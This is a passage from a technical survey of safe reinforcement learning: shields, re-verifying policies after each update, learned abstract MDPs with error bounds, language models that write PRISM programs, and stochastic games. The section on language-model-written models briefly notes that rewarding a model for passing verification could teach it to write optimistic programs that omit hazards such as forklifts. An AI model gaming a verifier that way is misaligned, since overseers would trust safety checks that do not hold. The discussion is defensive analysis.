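An agent learns about an action by trying it, so blocking the action also stops the agent from gathering evidence about it. This is a particular problem when the shield depends on data. A cautious shield treats an untried action much like one known to be dangerous. If it blocks the action, the agent never collects the data that could show the action is safe.

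Brorholt and colleagues found that such a shield can make the agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on. The shield then kept it on this route because the alternatives were less familiar, although some may have been safer. Optimistic shields, which use the best case within each range, let the agent explore more.

To keep collecting data, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random 5% of the time among all actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But ignoring the shield gives up the guarantee during training. Suppose a corridor robot prefers the short corridor and picks a corridor at random on 5% of its trips, even after a collision. At p = 0.1, its probability of two or more collisions is about 0.8% instead of zero.

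A shield can also distort what the agent learns from the actions it does take. If a post-shield replaces an action, the learner may credit the result to the action it proposed instead of the one the shield carried out. In Revel, the network learns nothing useful from steps in which the backup controller acts, and the bound on its regret gets worse the more often this happens. Fulton and colleagues tried penalising the agent for proposing blocked actions, but overall performance fell and the agent did not learn to avoid unsafe states.

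Researchers disagree about whether blocking actions limits what an agent can eventually learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields that only reject actions lack convergence guarantees in deep RL, and proposes adjusting the policy's action probabilities instead. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with a safety filter and still reach the best performance that the safety constraints permit. The results are compatible because convergence depends on the learning algorithm and the shield. A fixed shield that depends only on the current state leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, where Q-learning can converge under its usual conditions. A shield that changes during training changes the agent's environment. In three of the environments that Brorholt and colleagues tested,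 shield updates temporarily lowered the agent's reward.

The proof for safety filters also requires the designer to keep the same filter after training. Without it, the agent may be unsafe, because it never had to learn to avoid the blocked actions. For example, a corridor robot that always proposes the short corridor does just as well behind a post-shield as one that has learned to switch after a collision. If its designers remove the shield, its probability of two or more collisions at p = 0.1 returns to 0.264.

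## Checking again after each update

Designers can let the agent change its policy and verify each new version before it takes control, instead of using a shield to restrict the agent at every step. If the check fails, the agent keeps its old policy or tries a different change. Each check is like verifying a frozen policy, but it has to be repeated after every update, so much of the research aims to make it faster.

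### Plans that change one step at a time

Gordon worked out this cycle in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000. Her agents follow plans in the form of finite automata. A plan lists the actions allowed in each state and the state that follows. The next state can also depend on other agents' actions. Designers verify the plan before deployment. The agent then changes its plan one small step at a time and checks each new plan before using it.

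In Gordon's example, a rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. There are two requirements:

- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- Whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives some.

Deleting a transition from a plan needs no new check, because every sequence of actions the new plan allows was already possible under the old one. If all the old sequences met a requirement, the remaining ones do too. This holds even if the deleted transition was on the way to a required response, since the sequences that used it disappear as well. The agent still has to make sure the plan remains useful, because a plan that allows no sequences meets every requirement of this kind.

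Adding a transition is not safe in general, because it can allow new sequences. The risk is less obvious with the change that Gordon calls "stay", in which an action that used to take the agent to another state now leaves it where it is. For a single plan, this cannot break a "never" requirement, because no new action becomes possible, but it can break a requirement that something eventually happens. Suppose collecting a sample takes a rover to a state where it has to deliver. If collecting now leaves the rover in the same state, it can keep collecting forever without delivering.

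With several agents, a "stay" change can also break "never" requirements. In one of Gordon's examples, the lander used to switch from transmitting to receiving when the second rover was ready to deliver. After the change, the lander keeps transmitting, so the rover can deliver during a transmission, which the first requirement forbids. This combination of actions is new, even though the lander's plan contains no new action.

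### The half-billion-fold speedup

For changes that are not known in advance to be safe, Gordon developed incremental checks, which rely on the old plan having been correct. One method searches only from the states where a transition has changed. An even faster method applies when the agent permits a new action on an existing transition. For a "never" requirement, it only has to test whether the new action is forbidden.

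Gordon tested the methods on random plans for three agents. With 45 states per agent, the joint plan has 45<sup>3</sup> = 91,125 states. These are the average times over 30 runs, including the time to rebuild the joint plan where necessary:

| Change | Requirement | Full check | Fastest incremental check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a transition | Never | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s |
| Redirect a transition | Eventually responds | 0.77 s | 0.093 s |
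| Permit a new action | Never | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Permit a new action | Eventually responds | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The reported speedup of half a billion times comes from the last row, but that row compares two different tasks. The full check listed every violation, on average 12,553 per run, and could have been much faster if it had stopped at the first one. In the runs with redirected transitions, which produced no violations, the full check took less than a second.

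The fast test in the last row is also very cautious. Half of its verdicts on the 45-state plans wrongly rejected safe changes. Gordon points out that an agent can tolerate this, since it can try a long series of changes in the time one full check takes. The agent misses some improvements because of wrong rejections, but they do not make it unsafe.

### What carries over to probabilities

Gordon's plans contain no probabilities, and she says her method does not handle stochastic plans or time limits. But her result about deletion carries over to an MDP in which no policy has been fixed. Removing an action leaves only some of the original policies, so a bound that held for all of them still holds, provided every state keeps at least one action.

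Deleting a transition from a Markov chain can invalidate an earlier guarantee, because the probabilities of the remaining transitions have to rise to make up for the deleted one. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between a fast corridor, where the probability of a collision is 0.1, and a slow corridor, where it is zero. The probability of two or more collisions in ten trips is 0.086. Deleting the slow corridor raises this to 0.264.

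Gordon's incremental search works forward from a change to find new violations. With probabilities, the program also has to work backward, because a changed probability affects the values of all the states that can lead to the change. In the corridor robot's chain, a different choice after a first collision on trip 4 can change the values of at most five of the 51 existing states (the state after that collision and the four before it).

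*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes an incremental method for checking MDPs. The method divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another and, after a change, recomputes only the affected groups. One implementation reduced checking time by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Verification inside running software

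Calinescu and colleagues mainly propose running a probabilistic model checker as part of the software itself. The software monitors its environment, updates a model, checks its requirements and, if one fails, looks for a configuration that meets them all.

Their example is a medical-assistance system that relies on outside services to analyse patients' data, change their drugs and raise alarms. One requirement is that the probability of an analysis being followed by a failed alarm is at most 0.005. If the analysis works, it leads to an alarm with probability 0.12. With x as the failure rate of the alarm service and y as that of the analysis service, the probability is

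(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

For x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, this is about 0.0048, so the system meets the requirement. If monitoring shows that x has risen to 0.05, the result is 0.0060 and the system no longer meets the requirement. The software then checks which combinations of available services would satisfy all the requirements, and switches to one of them.

Calinescu and colleagues write that such checks provide "irrefutable proof" that the new configuration is correct, but the proof applies only to the model, whose failure rates are estimates. In the example, the requirement fails if x rises above about 0.0417. The system would need data from about 50,000 alarms to distinguish a rate of 0.04 from 0.0417 with 95% confidence. Researchers are still working on better estimation, as *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) shows.

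### Solving the model once as a formula

The expression for the failed alarm is an example of parametric model checking, in which the program treats unknown probabilities as symbols and computes the answer as a formula. When the estimates change, the software only has to insert the new numbers. Calinescu and colleagues report that computing the formula takes about as long as an ordinary check, and that evaluating it takes negligible time.

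The program finds the formula by solving the linear equations that relate each state's value to those of its successors. Models with loops usually produce fractions, such as q²/(q + 2p − 2pq) in a small example from *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023). The intermediate expressions can become very long. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein showed in *Parametric Markov Chains* (2017) that a form of Gaussian elimination that avoids fractions can speed up existing tools.

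A formula also shows which estimates matter most. In the medical example, a small change in x affects the result about 25 times as much as the same change in y. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, combine this kind of analysis with checks while the system is running. The formula also reveals that the requirement is easier to meet when the analysis service is less reliable, because a failed analysis never leads to an alarm. The system therefore needs its separate limit on service failures of any kind.

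For the corridor robot, the product chain gives the formula q<sup>3</sup> − q<sup>9</sup> − 6pq<sup>9</sup>, where q = 1 − p. Its value exceeds the limit of 0.15 when p is between about 0.13 and 0.45. A fleet operator could therefore check each new estimate of p immediately, without running a model checker.

The formula is valid only while the possible transitions stay the same. If an update lowers the robot's threshold from 0.15 to 0.14, the robot gives up the short corridor after a first collision on any of the first four trips, instead of the first three. This changes the structure of the chain, so the formula becomes q<sup>4</sup> − q<sup>9</sup> − 5pq<sup>9</sup>. At p = 0.1, the probability falls from 0.109 to 0.075.

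A formula can cover updates to a randomised policy if the policy's action probabilities are parameters too. If a robot takes the short corridor with probability x on every trip, one formula in x and p covers every version of the policy. But a neural network can assign different action probabilities in every state, so the formula may need thousands of parameters. According to *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021), the formula's length can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even in models without loops. Parametric checking therefore suits changes in a few environmental quantities much better than updates to a large network.

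### Accepting only safe improvements

Another way to decide on an update is to compare the new policy with the old one. As Delgrange explains, safe policy improvement keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better in all of them. If 𝓜 is this set and V<sub>M</sub>(π) is the value of policy π in model M, the condition is

V<sub>M</sub>(π<sub>new</sub>) ≥ V<sub>M</sub>(π<sub>old</sub>) for every M in 𝓜

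This version allows ties, so it guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. If 𝓜 contains the true model with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds with the same confidence.

Suppose the old policy always takes the slow corridor and earns 0.85 per trip, and the new one always takes the short corridor and earns 1 − p on average. The update is acceptable if p is at most 0.15 in every model in the set. After 471 short trips with 59 collisions, Hoeffding's inequality allows values of p up to 0.2. The designer has to reject the update, even though the observed collision rate of 0.125 makes the new policy look better. After 1,060 trips with 106 collisions, the upper limit is 0.15, so the designer can accept the update.

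The amount of data needed depends on how close the two policies are. If the observed rate were 0.14, it would take about 26,500 short trips. These would have to come from another source, because the old policy never uses the short corridor. Delgrange notes that existing methods need extensive data and work well mainly when the data already exist and the model is small enough to store in a table. Versions for deep RL are at an early stage.

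A comparison of the old and new policies must evaluate both in the same model. Suppose the old policy takes the short corridor on 80% of trips and the new one on 90%. If p is between 0.05 and 0.15, the old policy earns between 0.85 and 0.93 per trip, and the new one between 0.85 and 0.94. The ranges overlap, but the new policy earns at least as much as the old one for every possible p.

Like low regret, passing this test is no evidence of safety, since even the switch from the slow corridor to the short one can pass it. To guarantee safety, the designer has to add a limit on the probability of an accident in every model and divide the total permitted error among all the updates.

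### Two correct versions that fail together

Even if every version passes its check, an agent that switches between them may fail. Suppose a robot stands in front of an obstacle and can go round it on either side. Version A prefers the left side and version B the right:

| Position | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the obstacle | Go left | Go right |
| Left of the obstacle | Go to the goal | Return to the front |
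| Right of the obstacle | Return to the front | Go to the goal |

Each version reaches the goal with probability 1 from every position, in at most three steps. But if the robot starts in front of the obstacle with version A and switches versions after every step, version A sends it left and version B sends it back to the front. This repeats forever, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.

Switching policies almost doubled the risk of an accident in the earlier counterexample to van Wesel and Goodloe's argument for checking only what has changed. In this example, switching makes success impossible, even though nothing is random. Checking one version doesn't reveal the problem because the check assumes that this version will stay in control, while a learning agent may replace it halfway through the task.

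A similar problem can affect "never" requirements if the checks cover only runs from the starting position. Version B never goes to the left of the obstacle in these runs, so the checks would miss any dangerous action it might take there. The robot could still take that action after switching from A to B.

### Invariants that every version shares

One remedy is to find an invariant that all versions preserve. For a "never" requirement, this can be a safe region like the one in Revel. If no version can leave the region, the agent stays inside however often it switches versions.

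For a limit on the probability of an accident, the designer can assign a risk value V(s) to every state. The value is never negative and is 1 after an accident. Every version σ must satisfy

Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, σ(s), s′) · V(s′) ≤ V(s)

in every state s where the agent can still act. The expected risk value then never rises, whichever version is in control, so the probability of an accident is at most the value of the starting state.

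For the corridor robot, V can be the original robot's probability of reaching two collisions from each combination of trips and counts. At p = 0.1, V starts at 0.109. A new version that takes the slow corridor more often passes the test. A version that uses the short corridor after a collision on trip 3 fails, because the original robot's remaining risk at that point was 0. The probability of two collisions is at most 0.109, however often the fleet operator switches between versions that pass.

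With such a condition, it works to check only the changed parts, as van Wesel and Goodloe propose. If an update changes the action in ten states, only those ten need a new check. But the condition rejects some versions that would be safe on their own, because it limits the risk in every state as well as the total.

The agent is guaranteed to reach its goal if every version reduces the same measure of remaining distance at every step. No such measure exists for versions A and B. Version A moves from the front to the left side, so the left side would have to be closer to the goal, but version B moves from the left side to the front, which would require the opposite.

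### Choosing when to update

The other remedy is to switch versions only at safe points, such as the end of a delivery. Each delivery then runs under a single version, so the check of that version applies to the whole delivery. In the obstacle example, keeping each version for at least three steps would also be enough, since both versions reach the goal within that time.

The agent must be able to reach the next safe point under its current version, or the update will never be applied. The total risk still grows with the number of deliveries, as with shields that limit the risk per episode.

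Delaying updates can be dangerous. A corridor robot that could update its counts only after all ten trips would react to a collision no better than one whose counts were frozen before the first trip. It is better for designers to verify in advance a version that can react quickly, and to check larger changes to the learning rule separately.

The time each check takes also limits how quickly the agent can learn. The slowest check in Gordon's experiments took 2,871 seconds, which would allow about 30 new versions a day. An agent that updates its policy once a second would produce 2,871 versions during that check, and only the last could be checked next. The agent could meanwhile keep training a copy, but the training data would come from the older version still in use.

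The environment may also change during the check. Suppose a fleet makes one short trip a minute and p suddenly rises from 0.1 to 0.3. During a 48-minute check, the fleet would have about ten more collisions than if p had stayed at 0.1. Calinescu and colleagues point out that faster methods are worth the effort when an ordinary check takes longer than the time available to react. The fleet could also keep a verified fallback, such as always taking the slow corridor, and use it until the new version passes.

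## Verifying large learned models of the environment

Most of the methods so far require someone to specify at least which transitions are possible. That is rarely feasible when the state is a camera image or continuous sensor readings from an unfamiliar building. Checking a network's decisions one at a time requires no such model, but as Marzari and colleagues point out, small errors can still add up over a long run. Another option is to learn a small MDP from data, check the agent in it, and measure how far the MDP differs from the real environment.

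### Learning a small MDP together with the policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start from a policy that any RL algorithm may have trained. The agent follows this policy in the environment and records what happens. From the records, a neural network called a variational autoencoder learns three things:

- an encoder φ, which turns each real state s into a short string of bits, the latent state φ(s)
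- an MDP on the latent states, with its own transition probabilities and rewards
- a new policy that sees only the latent state

Ten bits give 1,024 latent states, few enough for a model checker to list. The agent can use the distilled policy in the real environment by encoding each state before it acts. The guarantees cover only this policy, so designers have to deploy it in place of the original.

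Some of the bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which the encoder copies from the real state, so the small MDP never merges a safe state with an unsafe one. A threshold on the angle is enough to label the states of a pole on a cart, but with camera images another program has to recognise collisions, and the method does not verify that program.

Variational autoencoders also tend to map nearly all states to the same one or two latent states. To prevent this, the method needs a careful training schedule and more frequent replay of rare situations. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) avoids the problem with a training objective based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Training is up to ten times faster.

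The newer method also predicts the bits of the next state one after another, whereas the older one treats them as independent. Suppose an agent's next state is the goal with probability 1/2 and one of two unsafe states with probability 1/4 each. One bit records whether the state is the goal, and another records whether it is unsafe. With independent bits, the probability of the goal state falls to 3/16, and states marked as both goal and unsafe get a total probability of 1/4.

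### How the errors limit the difference in value

Two losses measure how far the small MDP is from the environment. With R̄ and P̄ for the rewards and transition probabilities of the small MDP, they are

L<sub>R</sub> = E | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

L<sub>P</sub> = E [ TV( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ]

Here φP(· | s, a) is the true distribution of the next latent state. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. E is an average over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the distilled policy acts in the real environment.

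Let D be the average difference between the discounted probability of an accident in the real environment and in the small MDP. One step can contribute to this difference in two ways. The small MDP may give the wrong probabilities for the next latent state, which adds at most L<sub>P</sub> on average. The two values may also differ at the next state already, which adds D on average, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Discounting multiplies both by γ, so

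D ≤ γ (L<sub>P</sub> + D), and therefore D ≤ γ L<sub>P</sub> / (1 − γ)

For rewards, the corresponding bound is (L<sub>R</sub> + γ K L<sub>P</sub>) / (1 − γ), where K limits how much the values in the small MDP can vary.

Both bounds concern the average error over visited states. An average of 0.05 could mean that the error is 1 in 5% of those states and 0 in the rest. If episodes last 200 steps, the starting state accounts for one visit in 200, so the error there could be 200 times the average.

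The true probabilities are unknown, so the agent has to estimate L<sub>P</sub> from samples. At each step, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the small MDP assigned to the latent state that followed. The average of these numbers estimates an upper bound on L<sub>P</sub>. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to bring the estimates for both losses within ε with confidence 1 − δ. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, for which about 33,400 samples are enough. However, the inequality assumes independent samples, and successive steps of one run are not independent, so a single run may have to be longer.

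This estimate is too high whenever the environment is random. Suppose the small MDP describes the short corridor perfectly, with p = 0.1. It gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the trips and 0.1 on the others. The estimated loss is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.18, although the true loss is 0.

### The measured errors

Both methods were tried on five standard control tasks, in which the state consists of two to eight numbers and not an image. These are the results for the Wasserstein version with γ = 0.99. The bound in the fifth column follows from the formula above:

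| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on the error in a discounted probability | Computed discounted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| Drive a car up a hill | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Land a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
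| Swing up a pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

A probability cannot be wrong by more than 1, so these bounds give no information about the real risk of failure. The older method mostly had transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6. The 2021 paper presents these losses as limits on the difference in value, but its own formula first multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. A bound of 0.05 would therefore require a transition loss of about 0.0005.

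Better training alone may not reduce the losses enough, because grouping states also causes errors. Suppose a car rolls steadily through a group of states and always leaves it on the fourth step. The small MDP does not record how long the car has been there, so its best estimate of the probability of leaving is 1/4 at every step. The error is 1/4 on the first three steps and 3/4 on the fourth, an average of 0.375. Smaller groups reduce this error but make the MDP larger.

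The small MDPs are probably much better than the bounds suggest. When Delgrange and colleagues ran the distilled policies in the real environments, the average discounted reward differed from the computed one by 0.04 for the spacecraft and by 4.3 for the pendulum, which was the largest difference. With rewards scaled as the theory assumes, the total can range from −50 to 50. These test runs are useful evidence, but they do not provide a guarantee about failures.

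The computed failure probabilities are also discounted, so a value of 0.032 could mean either a 3.2% chance of failing immediately or a certain failure after about 340 steps.

### When the policy changes

The losses are averages over the states that one policy visits. If the agent keeps learning, its new policy visits other states, and the old losses may provide little information about the model's accuracy there.

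In Delgrange's warehouse, for example, the robot rarely entered the shortcut during training, so its learned model could miss the forklifts there completely and still have a small transition loss.

The corridor robot shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the old policy takes the short corridor on 1% of trips, and the robot uses it about ten times in 1,000 trips, never colliding. The learned model then gives a collision probability of 0 for the short corridor, while the true p is 0.1. Under the old policy, the transition loss is only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so over ten trips the predicted probability of at least two collisions is wrong by at most 0.01. If the robot now takes the short corridor every time, the model still predicts 0, but the true probability is 0.264. Measuring the loss again under the new policy would reveal the error, but the robot would have to make the dangerous trips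 to collect the data.

The encoder can become outdated too. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which chance sends the agent into a common branch or a rare one. An agent that always goes right gets the same reward in both, so nothing in its experience trains the encoder to distinguish them. But going up at the end of the common branch earns a bonus, while going up at the end of the rare branch brings a heavy penalty. If the encoder merges the two end squares, an agent that discovers the bonus will go up in both.

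### Safe policy improvement with deep RL

*Deep SPI* extends safe policy improvement to deep RL. It uses one learned model and limits how much the policy can change in each update, instead of comparing two policies in every model that fits the data. For every state and action, the ratio π<sub>new</sub>(a | s) / π<sub>old</sub>(a | s) may be at most C, where C is less than 1/γ.

The reason for this limit is that small changes multiply. A path of k steps can become up to C<sup>k</sup> times as likely under the new policy, while discounting reduces its weight by γ<sup>k</sup>. The total effect stays finite only if Cγ is below 1. If T is the average length of an episode under the old policy, the difference between the new policy's return in the environment and in the learned model is at most

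T · (L<sub>R</sub>/γ + K L<sub>P</sub>) / (1/C − γ)

where the losses come from the old policy's data. A second theorem covers improvement. The real gain from an update is at least the gain in the model minus a similar error term. An update is therefore safe in this sense if the predicted gain is larger than the error.

For γ = 0.99, C has to be below about 1.0101. A robot that takes the short corridor on 1% of trips would need about 390 updates to reach 50%. This gives the model time to learn about collisions while short trips are still rare, but it does not prevent the collisions. The theorem also requires the new policy to keep trying every action that the old one tried, so the agent can make a dangerous action rarer with each update but can never stop taking it completely.

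The error term is far too large to certify an update in practice. In an example with γ = 0.99, C = 1.005, episodes of 200 steps, rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and a discrete latent space, the formula allows a difference of about 4,000 even when the reward loss is zero and the transition loss is only 0.001. Two returns can differ by at most 100.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is a version of PPO that discourages large changes but does not forbid them. Common PPO settings also allow changes of 10% or 20%, far above the theorem's limit of 1% for γ = 0.99. The experiments therefore test whether the idea helps, and it seems to. In the maze, which the agents saw as raw pixels, ordinary PPO merged the two end squares and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them separate and earned about 8. DeepSPI also did better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games and predicted transitions more accurately than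 an earlier method that learns a model similarly.

Using the learned model to choose actions was harder. DreamSPI, a variant that trains its policy only on runs simulated by the model, learned sensible behavior in several games, but its median score was below that of the other methods. Delgrange and colleagues did no model checking and leave verification to future work. Their latent states are continuous, so a program such as PRISM could not list them.

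### The proposal for foundation world models

In his 2026 paper, Delgrange proposes to join these pieces into "foundation world models". Such a model would persist from one task to the next, consist of reusable parts, and carry a measure of how reliable each part is. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. It has four components:

- rewards that a program derives from a logical specification
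- verification that runs throughout learning
- continuous measurement of the error in the learned model
- new models and specifications that a language model writes when the agent meets something unfamiliar

Researchers have shown that some discounted logics are learnable from samples, measured the error of a learned model for one fixed policy, and proved the theorems in *Deep SPI*. They have not yet combined these results into an agent that checks a temporal-logic requirement after every update of a deep network.

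The continuous error measurement is meant to solve the shortcut problem. Each region of the model would have its own error estimate, updated as data arrive, and the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent had enough data. The estimates could also limit how many steps ahead the agent plans.

For the corridor robot, this is easy. Ten clean short trips are compatible, at 99% confidence, with any p up to 0.41, so a separate estimate for the short corridor would show the uncertainty that the average loss of 0.001 hides. It is much harder with images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Any estimate has to group similar images as one situation, and that grouping also needs to be checked. Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates are cautious and often assume that the data distribution stays the same.

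### Models written by a language model

The last component is a loop in which a language model writes programs for a model checker:

1. When the agent enters an unfamiliar part of the environment, the language model proposes specifications or subtasks, based on human instructions or the agent's first observations.
2. It writes a program, for example in PRISM's language, that describes how this part of the environment seems to work.
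3. A model checker tests the program against the specifications and reports counterexamples or inconsistencies.
4. The language model revises the program, and the agent uses the result to find a policy.
5. The agent follows the policy, records what happens, and returns to the first step.

For instance, if a corridor in the warehouse is blocked, the language model would refine the specification and write a new program, and the robot would plan a route around the obstruction.

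A model checker cannot detect when the program misdescribes the warehouse, because it compares the program only with a specification. Suppose the language model writes the corridor program with p = 0.05. The model checker correctly computes a probability of 0.038 for two collisions, well within the limit of 0.15. If the true p is 0.2, the real probability is 0.217, above the limit. Only data can expose the mistake. Four collisions in 20 short trips would be strong evidence against the program, since the chance of four or more is about 1.6% when p = 0.05. It is therefore safer to let the language model propose which transitions are possible and to estimate their probabilities from data.

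A missing transition is more dangerous. If the program leaves out the forklifts, a single encounter with one is enough to show that the program is wrong, but that encounter may itself be an accident.

Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. This could teach it to write consistent programs, but it could also favour optimistic ones, because a requirement is easier to meet in a model that leaves out forklifts. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new data. Delgrange himself warns of inconsistent programs, slow checks, and errors that grow as the loop repeats.

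No published system appears to run the whole loop, but researchers have built parts of it. The closest work on writing the model is *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* by Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026). They use a language model to turn written rules into a program that computes the next state. Their software accepts the program if it runs without errors and preserves stated invariants on a set of test cases, which is weaker than model checking. On three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time got none of them completely right.

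The same experiments confirm that a model can pass such checks and still be wrong. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the software accepted all of them, but each had at least one incorrect branch. The method also needs somebody to supply the rules, and it works only with symbolic states, such as counts and positions, so it does not solve the problem of images.

Other systems do use a model checker, though mostly without probabilities. The system in *PAT-Agent* (2025) writes models from descriptions in ordinary language and repairs them using the checker's feedback. It produced a verified model for all 40 test tasks, but the paper leaves probabilistic models for future work. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews seven studies in which language models write formal models for model checking. In one study, the researchers had to correct the models by hand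 before checking them.

The repair step works better when the language model writes the controller and somebody else supplies the environment model. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses a repair loop of this kind for planning heuristics. As soon as a heuristic violates a required property, the language model receives the state where the heuristic failed and writes a new version.

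*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM to check rules written by a language model. In the main example, an agent has to visit three places on a slippery grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The language model writes a short list of rules, such as one allowing any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal and cannot make it slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM then computes the worst result that the rules permit on each map.

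If the list fails, the language model receives the states where failures are most likely to begin, the rule responsible, and the risk of each move. In one case, the agent's probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The feedback showed that a rule had allowed a move with a 15% risk of collision. The language model added a condition that excludes such moves on every map.

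Before each run, the system checks its current rules on the new map. If they fail, it tries others from its library, and then prompts the language model for new ones. About 90% of the grid maps that the language model had not seen ended up with verified rules, compared with at most 77% for decision trees and policies from RL. Checking a stored list of rules was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new policy for the map.

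If the language model writes bad rules, PRISM rejects them, and by default the system postpones the run. Bad rules therefore cause delays but don't make the system unsafe, provided that the model of the map is correct. Arya and colleagues supply that model themselves, including the obstacle's path and the probability of slipping. In Delgrange's warehouse, someone would still have to know about the forklifts to include them in the model.

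## Several agents learning at once

In the methods so far, only one agent learns. If several robots in a warehouse learn, each is part of the others' environment. The usual models for several agents are stochastic games.

### What PRISM-games computes

A turn-based stochastic game has the same parts as an MDP, but each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator picks a robot's direction and the robot then picks its speed. In a concurrent stochastic game, the players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choices, and the next state depends on all their actions. For instance, two robots cross a row of three squares in opposite directions. If both try to enter the same square, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where they are.

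PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, answers two kinds of question about such games. The first is what a group of players, or coalition, can guarantee. The query

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F goal ]

returns the highest probability of reaching the goal that robot 1 can ensure, whatever the other players do. In a turn-based game, value iteration takes the maximum in the coalition's states and the minimum in all others. In a concurrent game, as Parker explains, the program has to solve a small matrix game in every state and every round. The best policies then often choose at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice.

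The second kind of question concerns Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own. There may be several, and PRISM-games normally searches for one with the highest total value across all players.

In both cases a policy may depend on the whole history, so a coalition's guarantee holds even if its opponents learn. But the guarantee requires the coalition to follow the policy the program found, which an agent that is still learning generally doesn't do. An equilibrium is also a property of particular policies. It doesn't determine whether learning agents will reach those policies or how many accidents they will have while learning.

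### Two robots in one corridor

Suppose two corridor robots each make ten trips, both travelling at the same time. The slow corridor has room for both. A robot alone in the short corridor never collides, but if both take it, they collide with probability 0.2. As before, a short trip without a collision earns 1, a collision earns each robot 0, and a slow trip earns 0.85.

| Policies | Expected total reward | Probability of two or more collisions |
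|---|---|---|
| One always short, one always slow | 18.5 | 0 |
| Both always slow | 17.0 | 0 |
| Both short with probability 0.75 on each trip | 17.0 | 0.31 |
| Both learn with the corridor robot's rule | 16.4 | 0.217 |
| Both always short | 16.0 | 0.624 |

A robot can guarantee itself at most 8.5, by always taking the slow corridor. The first row is an equilibrium with the highest possible total. The third row is also an equilibrium, because each robot earns 0.85 on average in either corridor and cannot gain by changing. A designer who knows only that the robots are in some equilibrium therefore cannot rule out collisions.

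The two learners start with the same counts and experience the same collisions, so their counts stay equal and they always choose the same corridor. With probability 0.488, they collide in the first three trips and both switch permanently to the slow corridor. Either robot could then earn 0.15 more per trip in the empty short corridor, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, but it persists because neither robot explores. On average, the learners do worse than two robots that always take the slow corridor.

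The robots would do better if they tossed a coin before each trip to decide which one gets the short corridor. Each would earn 0.925 per trip on average, without collisions. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a public random signal and no player gains by ignoring it. Parker reports that PRISM-games finds correlated equilibria 4 to 20 times faster than Nash equilibria.

Game analysis can reveal what agents might learn to do, although it does not describe learning itself. In one of Parker's examples, households share a small electricity grid and follow a protocol that spreads out their demand. Analysis with PRISM-games showed that a household could gain by ignoring the protocol. Learning agents could well have discovered this weakness by trial and error. Adding penalties reversed the incentive.

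### Learning that goes in circles

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which learning may not settle. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In a practical version, a patrol robot guards one of two doors each night and an intruder tries one. The robot earns 1 if they choose the same door and −1 otherwise, and the intruder earns the opposite.

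In the only equilibrium, the robot and the intruder each choose between the two doors with equal probability, and the robot catches the intruder with probability 0.5. If either favoured a door, the other could exploit it.

Now let both learn. Each keeps a running total of what each door would have earned against the other's policies so far. It then chooses a door with probability proportional to e raised to that door's total. Let x be the robot's probability of choosing the left door and y the intruder's. If learning is continuous, the policies change as follows:

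d/dt ln( x / (1 − x) ) = 2(2y − 1)

d/dt ln( y / (1 − y) ) = −2(2x − 1)

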